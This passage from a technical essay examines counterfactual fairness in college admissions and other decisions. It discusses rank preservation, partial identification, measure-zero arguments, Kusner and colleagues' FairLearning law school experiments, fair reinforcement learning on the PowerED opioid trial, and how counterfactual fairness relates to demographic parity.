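| 1 | Exactly 0.5 | Any policy that adds 0.5 to a₁ scores and then ignores race |
| 0.8 | Normal, with mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.6 | Only lotteries |
| 0 | Normal, with mean −0.5 and standard deviation 1 | Only lotteries |
| −1 | Exactly −1.5 | Any policy that treats a score of t in a₀ like −0.5 − t in a₁ |

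The last row allows the bizarre policy of admitting the best applicants from one group (a₀ applicants who score at least 1) and the worst from the other (a₁ applicants who score at most −1.5). If race reversed everyone's rank, this policy would be counterfactually fair, and the college's records would look exactly as they do under a constant shift.

De Lara illustrates the same point with an imaginary randomized trial. Patients receive a dose t between 0 and 10, and their health is normally distributed with mean 10 sin(πt/14) and variance 1. Alice received a dose of 4 and had a health score of 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. Three models are consistent with everything the trial could show, but they predict different scores for her at a dose of 6. In a model that preserves ranks, she would have scored about 6.9. In one that reverses ranks between the two doses, she would have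 scored about 12.6. In a third, where outcomes at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.61, her score would have been normally distributed around 8.0.

De Lara concludes that the choice between such models is arbitrary and that analysts should state it openly. Even if people agreed on a way to assign race at random, an experiment would show each person's outcome under only one race. De Lara also objects to the common assumption in technical papers, made "without loss of generality", that a variable increases with its noise term. This loses nothing for predictions and experiments, but for counterfactuals it imposes rank preservation, which can determine whether the college's cutoffs are fair.

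Data can still rule out some of the exceptions. If there is no confounding, a constant shift gives the two groups score distributions of the same shape. In the equations that Nilforoshan and colleagues use, the standard deviation is about 13.3 for a₀ and 11.5 for a₁, so anyone with enough scores from this college could reject a constant shift. They could not reject rank preservation, because it can pair up any two continuous distributions. The same records are compatible with a world where admitting the top tenth of each group is fair and with one where only lotteries are.

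A simpler case from Fawkes and Evans shows exactly how much the data leave open. The attribute and the outcome are both binary, so the outcome could be whether an applicant passes a test. There are four response functions: pass in either group, fail in either group, pass only in a₀, and pass only in a₁. Let p₀ and p₁ be the failure rates in the two groups, and let λ be the share of applicants who would fail in either. Once λ has a value, p₀ and p₁ determine the other three shares, but λ itself can be anything from max(0, p₀ + p₁ − 1) to min(p₀, p₁). The share of applicants whose result does not depend on race is

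1 − p₀ − p₁ + 2λ

Suppose that half of each group fails. Then λ can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2, and the share of unaffected applicants anywhere between 0 and 1. If λ = 1/2, race affects nobody's result, and the college can fairly admit everyone who passes. If λ = 0, changing any applicant's race would reverse their result, and the college could fairly admit a₀ applicants who pass and a₁ applicants who fail. For any value in between, all four response functions occur and only lotteries are fair. So the college cannot tell from equal pass rates whether admitting those who pass is counterfactually fair. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of statistical independences guarantees any minimum share of unaffected people.

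When pass rates differ, the data can rule out every policy except a lottery. This happens for every possible value of λ if 40% of a₀ and 70% of a₁ fail. Without confounding, a counterfactually fair policy must give each chance of admission to the same share of both groups, because changing a person's race doesn't change their chance. The test splits a₀ into 40% and 60% but a₁ into 70% and 30%, so a policy that gives different chances to those who pass and those who fail can't meet this requirement. When a test has a limited number of results, the shares would usually match only by coincidence.

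This argument is weaker for a test with many possible scores. If ability is continuous and race preserves ranks, rounding the scores to whole points makes an exact match between percentiles unlikely. The top-tenth policy then fails counterfactual fairness only because of applicants whose scores lie right at the cutoff, so race does not strongly affect its decisions.

In *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) try to compute the range of answers that the data often leave open. Their method finds causal graphs that fit the data and discards those that contradict what is known about the subject. For each remaining graph, it repeatedly draws functions and noise distributions that are compatible with the data, then reports an interval for the effect of interest. It works for any categorical data and does not assume linear equations.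 They applied it to COMPAS, a score that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending. An interval that excludes zero is evidence that a policy is unfair. To establish exact fairness, the interval would have to shrink to the single point zero, which would not happen in the pass-or-fail example even with unlimited data.

Other researchers get a single counterfactual answer by allowing fewer models. *CAFE* (2026) proves that if two models have additive noise, share a causal graph and fit the same data, they agree about each individual's counterfactuals, because their functions can differ only by constants, which cancel. *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity* (2026) studies outcomes that do not always increase with the noise. To agree on counterfactuals in that case, models that fit the same data must also match each other's background terms in a compatible way. *Counterfactual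 Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) addresses variables with several dimensions, which have no single ranking to preserve.

These results do not help a college decide whether its applicants are an exception to the theorem. If race affects the score directly and the noise is additive, race shifts every score by the same amount, and cutoffs that differ by that amount are fair. The data determine the size of the shift, but assuming additive noise already rules out the possibility that only lotteries are fair.

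### What "measure zero" is worth

Nilforoshan and colleagues explain that if a property holds for almost every distribution, meaning all but a set of measure zero, then it holds with probability 1 for anyone whose uncertainty about the right distribution has a density on the simplex. Proposition 4.6 should therefore persuade people whose uncertainty about causal models has this form.

But not everyone's uncertainty can be described by a density. A density gives probability zero to the hypothesis that race shifts every score equally, and to the hypothesis that belonging to a disadvantaged group never raises anyone's score. Many people would consider the second a serious possibility, so requiring a density looks like a substantial assumption. Allowing for that possibility may still leave the college with a lottery, as the three-level test showed.

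The result also depends on the family of models one starts with. A smooth change of coordinates within a family keeps sets of measure zero at measure zero, but switching to another family can reverse the conclusion. For example, one family contains all the models in which the score equals βA + U, where A is 0 or 1, β is any number, and U is normal noise. In each of these models, changing A from 0 to 1 shifts everyone's score by the same amount, β. Every model in this family is therefore an exception to the theorem, and a lottery is never the only fair policy. Researchers choose such families because they are easy to estimate and interpret.

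A similar dispute has gone on for decades in causal discovery, the attempt to infer a causal graph from data. Many of its methods assume faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data only where the graph implies it. The assumption fails if two effects cancel. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (2025) works through a linear model in which X₁ affects X₃ both directly, with strength a₁₃, and through X₂, with strengths a₁₂ and a₂₃. The covariance of X₁ and X₃ is

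a₁₃ + a₁₂a₂₃

If a₁₂ = 2, a₂₃ = 3 and a₁₃ = −6, the covariance is zero, although X₁ affects X₃ along two routes.

Meek (1995), in *Strong Completeness and Faithfulness in Bayesian Networks*, proved that for a given graph, unfaithful discrete distributions have measure zero. The proof uses the same fact about polynomials as Proposition 4.6, and Fawkes and Evans note that their results resemble Meek's. *Causal Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2026) uses the same argument to dismiss exact cancellations in its own linear model. In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) also assume that no causal effects cancel exactly, and they show that counterfactually fair predictors can then be the most accurate ones in an unbiased population.

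One can answer doubts about the choice of measure by showing that the exceptions are rare in a sense that doesn't require one. *Are Bayesian networks typically faithful?* (2024) proves that unfaithful distributions are nowhere dense, meaning that they do not fill even a small region of the space of distributions compatible with the graph. The exceptions in Proposition 4.6 are also nowhere dense, because each requires some response function to have probability zero, and raising all such probabilities slightly removes the exception. This argument does not address the concerns of a researcher who has reasons to work with a smaller family of models.

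Critics of faithfulness argue that some systems produce cancellations for a reason. In *When to expect violations of causal faithfulness and why it matters*, Andersen (2013) argues that complex evolved systems are likely to violate faithfulness because they have mechanisms for maintaining an equilibrium. Andersen adds that a system that only comes close to violating faithfulness can cause the same problems for inference. *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* (2026) observes that researchers have no principled way to choose among the many assumptions available to them.

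Relying on measure zero is harder to justify for counterfactual fairness than for faithfulness. An unfaithful linear model needs a numerical coincidence, such as −6 exactly cancelling 2 × 3, unless something in the system produces it. A constant shift needs no such coincidence. It only requires race to have the same effect on everyone, and the college can then choose cutoffs to match that effect, whatever its size. A mistake is also harder to correct. More data can reveal a small dependence that was mistaken for independence, but no amount of data on race and continuous scores can distinguish rank preservation from a correlation of 0.99.

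The remaining defense is the original one by Nilforoshan and colleagues, that race affects different people differently. Its strength depends on how the attribute affects the covariates. Suppose a testing agency adds five points to every a₁ applicant's score before the college sees it, and race has no other effect on scores. The shift is then constant by design, and the college can fairly use a cutoff five points higher for a₁. Now suppose that race also affects scores through schooling, as in the running example. It would be surprising if different schooling changed every applicant's score by the same amount, or kept everyone in the same rank. If the effect varies as it does in that example, the college is again left with a lottery, with or without the five points.

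## Methods that use affected covariates and aim to stay counterfactually fair

Several published methods use information from test scores and other covariates that the protected attribute affects. They are designed to infer a quantity from the score that race does not change, such as an applicant's knowledge or the gap between the applicant's score and their group's average. If the college can compute this quantity exactly from what it observes, its applicants are an exception to the theorem, and it can use the quantity and stay counterfactually fair. If the college can only estimate the quantity, the estimate would usually have been different had the applicant been of another race.

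### Three levels of assumption

Kusner and colleagues published an algorithm called FairLearning together with their definition of counterfactual fairness. It needs a causal model and past records that include the outcome to predict.

1. For each person in the records, use the causal model to find the probability distribution of the background variables U, given that person's covariates.
2. Draw several values of U from this distribution, and make one copy of the record for each draw.
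3. Fit a function g that predicts the outcome from U and the non-descendants of A, and from nothing else.
4. For a new person, average g over the distribution of U given that person's covariates.

The function g never sees a test score. Scores matter only as evidence about U, and how much evidence they provide depends on what the modeler is willing to assume. Kusner and colleagues distinguish three levels:

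- Level 1 uses only observed covariates that A does not affect. The modeler needs to know which covariates these are, but not how anything else works.
- Level 2 adds unobserved variables that help cause the observed ones, such as a student's knowledge. The observed covariates do not determine these variables, so the algorithm has to infer them.
- Level 3 assumes that each affected covariate equals a function of its direct causes plus an error term. Subtracting the function from the observed value gives the error term exactly.

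### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tried the algorithm on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade (FYA) from race (R), sex (S), earlier grade-point average (GPA) and entrance exam score (LSAT). They fitted the models to 80% of the students and tested them on the rest. Level 1 was no use because they had no unaffected covariates.

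For Level 2, they assumed that a single unobserved variable, knowledge (K), influences all three results:

- K ~ Normal(0, 1)
- GPA ~ Normal(b_G + w_G K + r_G R + s_G S, σ_G)
- LSAT ~ Poisson(exp(b_L + w_L K + r_L R + s_L S))
- FYA ~ Normal(w_F K + r_F R + s_F S, 1)

The Poisson distribution describes random counts. "Counterfactual Fairness" estimates K for each student with Stan, a program for Bayesian inference, and then predicts FYA from K using a predictor called Fair K.

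The Level 3 predictor, Fair Add, is simpler. It uses one regression to predict GPA from race and sex and another to predict LSAT from them. It then predicts FYA from only each student's residuals, the actual GPA and LSAT values minus the predicted ones.

Running one regression on all the variables, including race, worked for the car insurer in the earlier example because race had no effect on accidents. Kusner and colleagues contrast this with a university where gender affects success after graduation. In a linear version, with gender as A, grades are X = αA + βU and success is Y = γU + ηA. A regression of Y on X and A gives γU + ηA, which changes with gender. Fair Add avoids this by dropping race and sex after computing the residuals.

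| Predictor | Inputs | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race, sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA, LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair Add (Level 3) | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |
| Fair K (Level 2) | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

Fair Add has a lower error than Fair K, but this is not evidence that its causal model is correct, because residuals can predict grades well even if a student's residuals would have been different had the student been of another race.

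To test for unfairness, Kusner and colleagues treated the fitted Level 2 model as the truth, simulated students from it, and changed their race or sex. Changing race shifted the Full model's predictions noticeably and the Unaware model's predictions less. Changing sex made little difference because the fitted effects for men and women were close (0.93 and 1.06 for GPA, and 1.1 for both on the LSAT). They ran this comparison only for these two baselines, and considered the two fair predictors fair by construction, provided the causal model is right.

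### What the college would have computed for the same applicant

The last step of FairLearning uses the covariates that the college actually sees. If the applicant's race had been different, the college would have seen different covariates and might have made a different prediction.

Suppose a method infers the background variables U from the covariates X, then predicts from U and the non-descendants of the protected attribute. The prediction is counterfactually fair if X determines U exactly, meaning U = h(X) for some function h. The counterfactual covariates X(a′) come from the same background variables, so applying h to them gives the same U. The non-descendants also stay the same, so the prediction does too.

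An applicant's residual is their GPA minus their group's average, and race doesn't affect it if race shifts everyone's GPA by the difference between the group averages. Suppose the average is 3.2 in a₀ and 3.0 in a₁. An a₁ applicant with a GPA of 3.4 has a residual of 0.4. As a member of a₀, they would have had a GPA of 3.6 and the same residual. Fair Add therefore relies on the constant-shift exception and doesn't contradict the theorem. However, the shift can't be exactly constant on a scale that stops at 4.0, because a student with a 3.9 can't gain 0.2.

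The answer changes when the college can only estimate U. Suppose a test score depends on ability K and luck V, which are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The score is K + V in a₀, but 2K + V in a₁, where ability makes more difference. Race is independent of both K and V. Given a score t, the average value of K is t/2 in a₀ and 2t/5 in a₁. The college uses these averages as its estimates. Take an applicant with K = 1 and V = 1:

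| | As a member of a₀ | As a member of a₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Ability K | 1 | 1 |
| Test score | 2 | 3 |
| College's estimate of K | 1 | 1.2 |

The applicant's ability is the same in both worlds, but the college's estimate of it differs, and the differences don't average out. The a₀ applicants who score 2 would have scored 3 on average in a₁, and the college would have estimated their ability at 1.2 on average instead of 1. If the college admitted everyone with an estimate of at least 1.1, it would reject all of these applicants, although it would have admitted about 64% of them as members of a₁. With this cutoff, it would admit about 6% of a₀ and 11% of a₁.

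The sufficiency lemma still holds, but it applies to g(K), the prediction that someone who knew K would make. Given the covariates the applicant actually has, a change of race would not change g(K), so g(K) meets the formal definition. But the college can't use g(K), and instead uses the average of g(K) given race and score, which is a function of affected covariates. In this example, every pair of scores is possible and there is no confounding, so by the squared-difference argument only a constant prediction is counterfactually fair.

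Kusner and colleagues note in their supplement that if the covariates do not determine U, predictions averaged over U will typically depend on A. They regard this as a comparison between different people, which counterfactual fairness does not restrict. But the table above compares one applicant with the same applicant's counterfactual.

An estimate of K can stay the same when race changes, even if K itself remains unknown. Suppose race again shifts the score by a constant, so that the score is K + V in a₀ and K + V + 1 in a₁. To estimate K, the college would subtract 1 from the a₁ scores and halve the result. It could not separate ability from luck, but it would know their sum exactly, and race does not affect the sum.

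Fair K's estimate of K, a student's knowledge, would generally change with race even if the Level 2 model were exactly right. This is because race multiplies the expected score in its LSAT equation by a fixed factor, so it changes the scores of more knowledgeable students by more points.

### Measuring the remaining differences

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Counterfactual Fairness Through Auxiliary Variables*, tested Fair K on 20,412 law students, with race as the protected attribute. They trained a separate generative model to produce each student's counterfactual records, then compared the predictions for different races using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution would have to move to match another. If a predictor is counterfactually fair, the distance is zero.

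| Predictor | Root mean squared error | Distance between predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.940 | 0 |
| Full | 0.883 | 82.7 |
| Unaware | 0.917 | 12.4 |
| Fair K | 0.904 | 3.98 |
| EXOC | 0.902 | 3.88 |

Fair K removes most of the difference and keeps more than half of the Full predictor's improvement in accuracy over a constant prediction. Some of the remaining difference may arise because the generative model and the Level 2 model give different counterfactuals, so this experiment can't show how much of it comes from estimating K.

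Tian and colleagues propose EXOC, which assumes that race has an unobserved cause and predicts grades from both this cause and K. Race does not affect its own causes, so they are legitimate inputs in principle. But EXOC has to infer the cause from observed data that include race and affected covariates, so it has the same problem with estimates.

The method also has a setting that trades accuracy for fairness. On simulated law students, raising it from 1 to 2 reduced the distance from 3.9 to 2.8 and increased the prediction error from 0.875 to 0.909. Only the constant predictor had a distance of zero. Tian and colleagues aim for approximate fairness, which allows predictions to differ by a limited amount, so their results do not conflict with a theorem about exact fairness.

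### Mixing factual and counterfactual predictions

A predictor can use the scores a person would have had in each group instead of inferring background variables. Silva illustrates this with an example from a 2022 paper by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, in which two law school applicants have the same GPA but one has a disability that makes studying much harder. They objected that a counterfactually fair predictor might treat the disabled applicant as only average. Silva responds by adding each applicant's GPA with the disability to their GPA without it, giving both a positive weight. The disabled applicant's total is at least as high as the other's, because the disabled applicant would have done at least as well without the disability and the other applicant would have done no better with it.

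This requires both GPAs, and the college sees only one. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, make two assumptions that determine the missing one:

1. A is independent of U.
2. Within each group, the relationship between U and the other covariates is one-to-one.

The second assumption, invertibility, is that a person's covariates determine U, and U determines the covariates they would have had in the other group. Each person therefore has exactly one possible counterfactual.

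Let φ(x) be the most accurate prediction for someone with covariates x, without any fairness requirement. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of the two groups in the population. Zhou and colleagues prove that the most accurate counterfactually fair prediction is

p₀ φ(X(a₀)) + p₁ φ(X(a₁))

For a member of a₀, the first term uses the actual covariates and the second uses the counterfactual ones. If the same person were a member of a₁, the roles would be reversed but the sum would be the same. Mixing in this way makes any predictor counterfactually fair, as long as the counterfactual covariates are correct.

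To see why this mixture is the most accurate one, consider people who share the same U. Let m₀ be their average outcome if they belong to a₀, and m₁ if they belong to a₁. A fair predictor must give all of them the same number c. Apart from noise that no predictor could remove, the expected squared error is

p₀(m₀ − c)² + p₁(m₁ − c)²

This is smallest at c = p₀m₀ + p₁m₁, which is the mixture. The error that remains is p₀p₁(m₁ − m₀)². Averaging over U gives the price of exact fairness:

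excess error = p₀p₁ E[(m₁ − m₀)²]

Fairness therefore adds no prediction error if race (A) makes no difference to the outcome once U is known. Otherwise, the increase in error grows with the square of that difference. For yes-or-no outcomes with error measured by log loss, the increase equals the mutual information between A and the outcome given U, which measures how much knowing A improves prediction of the outcome when U is already known.

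Two of the simulations by Zhou and colleagues show how much the increase in prediction error from exact fairness can vary. In both, A is 0 or 1, X = A + U, and U and the noise are standard normal. If Y = X + U + noise, m₁ − m₀ is always 1. With groups of equal size, exact fairness raises the smallest possible mean squared error from 1 to 1.25. If Y = X³ + U + noise instead, m₁ − m₀ equals 3U² + 3U + 1, and its square averages 43, so the smallest possible error rises from 1 to 11.75.

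In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues compared the mixture with Kusner and colleagues' predictor, which uses U, and with a third method that combines U with the average of a person's factual and counterfactual covariates. When all three had the true counterfactuals, none of their predictions changed with A, and the mixture had the lowest error. Its lower error must come from learning with limited data. Because A is independent of U, the best possible prediction from U alone is p₀m₀ + p₁m₁, which is the mixture.

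When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the counterfactuals, every method became less fair and less accurate, but the mixture did best at each level of error. When they instead shifted all the counterfactuals by the same small amount, the other two methods were fairer than the mixture.

They also simulated law students from a model fitted to the real survey, with gender as the protected attribute, and hid the true counterfactuals from the methods. Here they trained the underlying predictor on both actual students and estimated counterfactual students, giving each counterfactual student the grade of the corresponding actual student. This version of the mixture was fairer than the alternatives and more accurate than all of them except a predictor with no fairness requirement, which was the least fair.

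None of this contradicts the theorem, because the theorem doesn't apply under invertibility. In that case, the covariate values fall into pairs, and changing a person's race only moves them from one member of a pair to the other. Constant shifts, rank preservation and rank reversal all produce such pairs.

Zhou and colleagues expect that invertibility need not hold exactly in practice, as long as X contains a lot of information about U within each group. They prove that if the estimated counterfactuals are never off by more than ε, and the predictor changes by at most L when X changes by 1, then changing A changes the mixed prediction by at most Lε on average. This bound still assumes that each person has a single true counterfactual to estimate.

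In the earlier example of normal test scores with a correlation of 0.8, an a₀ applicant who scored 1 would have scored 0.3 on average in a₁, but no formula can predict the missing score closely. If the college uses the average of 0.3 in its place and weights the two scores equally, the applicant's result is (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65. The same applicant would have received 0.47 on average as a member of a₁, so the averaging equation fails.

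### Repeated decisions about the same patient

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize the total reward from a series of decisions. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies it to PowerED, a trial with patients at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, software chose one of three treatments for each patient: a short automated call, a longer recorded call, or 20 minutes with a live counselor. The data cover 207 patients over 12 weeks. The policy's inputs are each patient's pain score and a score for how much pain interferes with their life. The reward is 7 minus the patient's self-reported risk score for opioid use.

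Ignoring ethnicity would not make this policy fair. Wang and colleagues cite research finding that Hispanic Americans are more sensitive to pain but, for cultural reasons, often report fewer pain conditions. A policy that relied on reported pain could give them too few live calls.

One method gives the policy each patient's estimated scores in every group. Suppose average reported pain in the first week is 5 in group a₀ and 4 in group a₁. An a₁ patient who reports 5 is one point above average, so their estimated score in a₀ is 6, and the policy receives the pair (6, 5). An a₀ patient who reports 6 produces the same pair, so the policy gives both patients the same chance of each treatment.

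Later weeks are harder, because the attribute also influenced the previous weeks. Let sₜ be a patient's scores in week t, and let cₜ be the treatment. Wang and colleagues fit a function μ that predicts this week's scores from last week's scores, last week's treatment and the group. For a patient in group a, the estimated scores in group a′ are

sₜ(a′) = sₜ − μ(sₜ₋₁, cₜ₋₁, a) + μ(sₜ₋₁(a′), cₜ₋₁, a′)

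The first two terms give this week's residual. The last term uses last week's counterfactual scores to predict what the patient would have reported in the other group. The software therefore has to store those scores when it makes decisions about real patients. The method estimates rewards in the same way and averages them across groups, weighting each group by its share of the population. A standard learning algorithm can then learn a policy from the converted data.

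The formula keeps past treatments as they were, so if a patient did not get live calls in earlier weeks because of their group, the method does not undo the effects. Wang and colleagues also describe a stricter definition that would undo them, and note that it leads to lower rewards.

The method assumes that a patient's history determines every noise term exactly and that the noise is additive. Wang and colleagues state both assumptions and acknowledge that additivity can be restrictive. Together, the assumptions let the software solve for the noise, much as Fair Add does, so the method is one of the exceptions to the theorem.

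*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning*, from August 2026, replaces additivity with the weaker assumption that each score and each reward has its own single noise term and always increases with it. Suppose a patient's pain score is at the 90th percentile for people in their group with the same scores and treatment last week. The patient's counterfactual pain score is then the 90th percentile for the other group, given the patient's counterfactual scores last week and the same treatment. This is rank preservation applied one week at a time, so it is also an exception.

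Both studies measure unfairness as the share of weekly decisions that would change if the protected attribute did, taking the worst pair of groups if there are more than two. The 2026 study compares both methods on the PowerED data:

| Policy | Education | Ethnicity | Sex | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the attribute | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Ignores the attribute | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
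| Residuals (2025) | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Percentiles (2026) | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The percentile method did best on education and ethnicity, but ignoring the attribute worked better on sex. This may be because sex has little to do with the pain scores, in which case estimating counterfactuals mostly adds errors. In their own analysis of the same trial, Wang and colleagues found that the residual method changed 6% to 16% of decisions, compared with 8% to 21% for a policy that ignores the attribute.

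If either method's assumptions hold, the remaining unfairness should shrink as the estimates improve. Simulations in the 2026 study support this. The percentile method became fairer as the training data grew from 100 to 2,000 patients, and it was fairer than every alternative except random treatment. The residual method did worse because the simulated noise was not additive.

In the 2025 analysis of this trial, a random policy had an estimated total reward of 56.5 to 56.7, only slightly less than the residual method's 56.9 to 57.1. The standard deviations across repeated runs were about 0.2 to 0.5, so these results are only weak evidence that the residual method does better than a random policy.

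The unfairness figures also depend on the assumptions they are supposed to test. Nobody knows what a real patient would have reported as a member of another group, so the 2026 study calculates its measure from counterfactuals that the percentile method itself estimates. This test can't detect a failure of rank preservation. It would have shown no unfairness for the two cutoffs in the earlier example where scores had a correlation of 0.99, although those cutoffs are not counterfactually fair.

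## Which variables a counterfactually fair policy may still use

A college that cannot compute its applicants' counterfactual scores usually cannot use their actual scores either. It may still use variables that race does not affect, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the application form also asks for age, and race has no effect on age. Nilforoshan and colleagues point out that a counterfactually fair college would then admit students by age alone. Two 19-year-olds would have the same chance even if one had the best score in the country and the other the worst. The college could admit everyone over 30 and nobody else, because counterfactual fairness with respect to race puts no limits on how a policy treats age. Nilforoshan and colleagues allow that such a restrictive policy might sometimes be desirable, but they consider it a largely unintended result of the mathematics.

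If the college also thinks age discrimination is unfair, it can add age to the protected attributes. It then has no permitted variables left, so it must hold a lottery.

### Variables that differ by race although race does not affect them

A variable can be strongly correlated with race even if race has no effect on it, for example because of selection. Suppose half of each group in the population is under 25. Everyone in a₀ applies to the college, and so does everyone aged 25 or over in a₁, but only half of the younger members of a₁ apply. Two thirds of the a₁ applicants are then at least 25, compared with half of the a₀ applicants. If the college admits exactly the applicants who are at least 25, it accepts a larger share of a₁ applicants, but the policy is still counterfactually fair because no applicant's age would have been different had their race been different.

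A variable may also be unaffected by race because it is a cause of race, such as the mother's race in an example from Kusner and colleagues. The mother's race comes before the applicant's in the causal order, so it stays the same when the applicant's race changes. Suppose that 90% of a₀ applicants and 10% of a₁ applicants have a mother from a₀. The college could admit exactly the applicants with a₀ mothers and satisfy counterfactual fairness, even though it would accept 90% of a₀ applicants and only 10% of a₁ applicants.

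The college could even use test scores if they are not descendants of the applicant's own race. For example, a mother's race might affect where her family can live, and the neighborhood might determine the quality of the schools. If the applicant's own race has no further effect on the score, a single cutoff for everyone is counterfactually fair, even though discrimination against the applicants' parents explains the entire gap in scores.

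Kusner and colleagues argue that if this seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the definition. They write that the protected attributes should typically include their own causes, a property called ancestral closure, so a college that protects race should also protect the mother's race. In the neighborhood example, the score would then be a descendant of a protected attribute, and the college could use neither the score nor the mother's race.

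Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic later described closure as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. Silva replied in 2024 that it was never a fundamental part of the definition. Silva takes responsibility for the confusing presentation, and says the paragraph about closure came out of a discussion with reviewers and was meant only to show why people might reconsider which attributes they protect. After drawing the causal graph, a modeler may protect all of an attribute's causes, some of them or none.

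There are good reasons not to make closure automatic. If the protected attribute is a disability and some applicants became disabled in car accidents, closure would also protect whether a person drives and everything that driving affects. But without closure, the policy that admits applicants by their mother's race is counterfactually fair unless someone decides to protect that variable too.

### When acceptance rates must be equal

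Demographic parity requires a policy to give positive decisions at the same rate in every group. The policy based on the mother's race violates it, with rates of 90% and 10%. Yet Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claim that counterfactual fairness and demographic parity are basically equivalent.

Half of this claim is correct if there is no confounding. The proof compares four acceptance rates:

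E[D | A = a₀] = E[D(a₁) | A = a₀] = E[D(a₁) | A = a₁] = E[D | A = a₁]

The first equality follows from counterfactual fairness, averaged over everyone in a₀. The second holds because, without confounding, members of both groups would have the same distribution of covariates if they all belonged to a₁. The third holds because members of a₁ already belong to a₁. So both groups have the same acceptance rate. ∎

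Rosenblatt and Witter get the same result by assuming that the background variables are independent of the protected attributes. They note that none of the causal models they knew of had arrows into A. Adding the mother's race to the graph introduces such an arrow, so the second equality can fail. In the age example, the equality fails because selection makes age and race dependent among the applicants.

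Closure would remove the first of these problems. Suppose all background terms are independent and the protected attributes include all of their own causes in the model. Their values then depend only on their own background terms. Any variable they don't affect depends only on other background terms, so it is independent of them. If the college protects both the applicant's race and the mother's race, and there is no selection, a policy that uses only the remaining variables must have the same acceptance rate for all four combinations of the two.

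A weaker guarantee still holds when there is confounding. Fawkes and Evans prove that a counterfactually fair decision is independent of A among people who share the same values of a valid adjustment set, a set of variables that accounts for the confounding. In the example, the mother's race is such a set. The college admits every applicant with an a₀ mother and no applicant with an a₁ mother, regardless of the applicant's own race.

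*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) proves that, in a model of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, counterfactual fairness implies equal overall admission rates for men and women. In 1973, Berkeley admitted about 44.2% of its 8,442 male applicants and 34.6% of its 4,321 female applicants. The gap largely disappeared within departments, because women tended to apply to departments that were harder to get into. Bhadane and colleagues assume that sex affects both the choice of department and the admission decision, and that nothing confounds sex with either. Under these assumptions, the gap in overall rates shows that admissions were not counterfactually fair, even if no department treated men and women differently.

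Their proof also works if an unobserved variable influences both the choice of department and the decision. Parity therefore doesn't require the whole model to be free of confounding, as long as nothing confounds the protected attribute.

### Equal rates do not make a policy counterfactually fair

Rosenblatt and Witter also argue in the other direction, from parity to counterfactual fairness. They start with any predictor that satisfies parity, define a person's background variable U as its prediction, and let a new predictor output U. Changing A does not change U, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair, and it makes the same predictions as the old one.

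Silva objects that this treats a mathematical construction as a real cause. Calling a prediction a background variable does not prevent race from affecting the covariates used to compute it. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their setting has no given causal model, so they can build one of their choice, whereas in the theorem by Nilforoshan and colleagues the causal model is given.

One method that Rosenblatt and Witter recommend shifts and rescales the predictions in each group so that every group has the same mean and standard deviation. This produces parity if the predictions are normally distributed in each group. Silva's counterexample uses nearly the same formula, subtracting the group's mean from a person's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation.

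In the earlier example of normal test scores, a cutoff one standard deviation above each group's mean (1 for a₀ and 0.5 for a₁) accepts about 16% of each group, so the policy satisfies parity exactly. But it is counterfactually fair only if an applicant's two possible scores have a correlation of exactly 1.

The construction by Rosenblatt and Witter does show a correct but weaker result, that every deterministic predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair in some causal model that fits the data. Let U be the predictor's prediction, and suppose that a person in group a with background variable U gets covariates at random from the real members of that group who have this prediction. This model would produce the same data as the real world because parity gives U the same distribution in every group. In the model, changing a person's race would change their covariates but never their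 prediction.

As with the pass-or-fail test, the predictor can be unfair under other models that fit the same data. Equal acceptance rates therefore cannot prove that a policy is counterfactually fair, although a gap in rates can prove that it is unfair when there is no confounding.

Anthis and Veitch do find that counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness metric in some settings. In one, race affects whether the police record a crime but not whether a person commits it, and a predictor of crime is counterfactually fair if and only if it satisfies parity. In another, selection depends on the outcome, and counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds, which requires groups to have equal prediction rates among people with the same outcome. These results assume that causal effects never cancel exactly, which is hard to justify for a predictor that someone has adjusted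 to equalize rates. Silva's example of X − A, where X = A plus noise, reaches parity by cancelling the effect of A on X.

### Who decides what race affects

Which variables a policy may use depends on what it means for an applicant's race to have been different. Anthis and Veitch illustrate the difficulty with Bob, a hypothetical Black defendant. If Bob had been White, would his parents have been White, and their parents too? Would he have grown up in the same majority-Black neighborhood? They leave these questions open and say the literature has no established answers.

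Each answer gives the college a different list. Suppose it sees an applicant's age, mother's race, childhood address and test score, and consider three possible changes:

| What would have been different | What it would affect | What the college may use |
|---|---|---|
| Only the race the committee perceives | Nothing else in the application | Age, mother's race, address and score |
| The applicant's race from birth, in the same family and home | Treatment at school, and so the score | Age, mother's race and address |
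| The race of the whole family, going back generations | Mother's race, address, schooling and score | Age |

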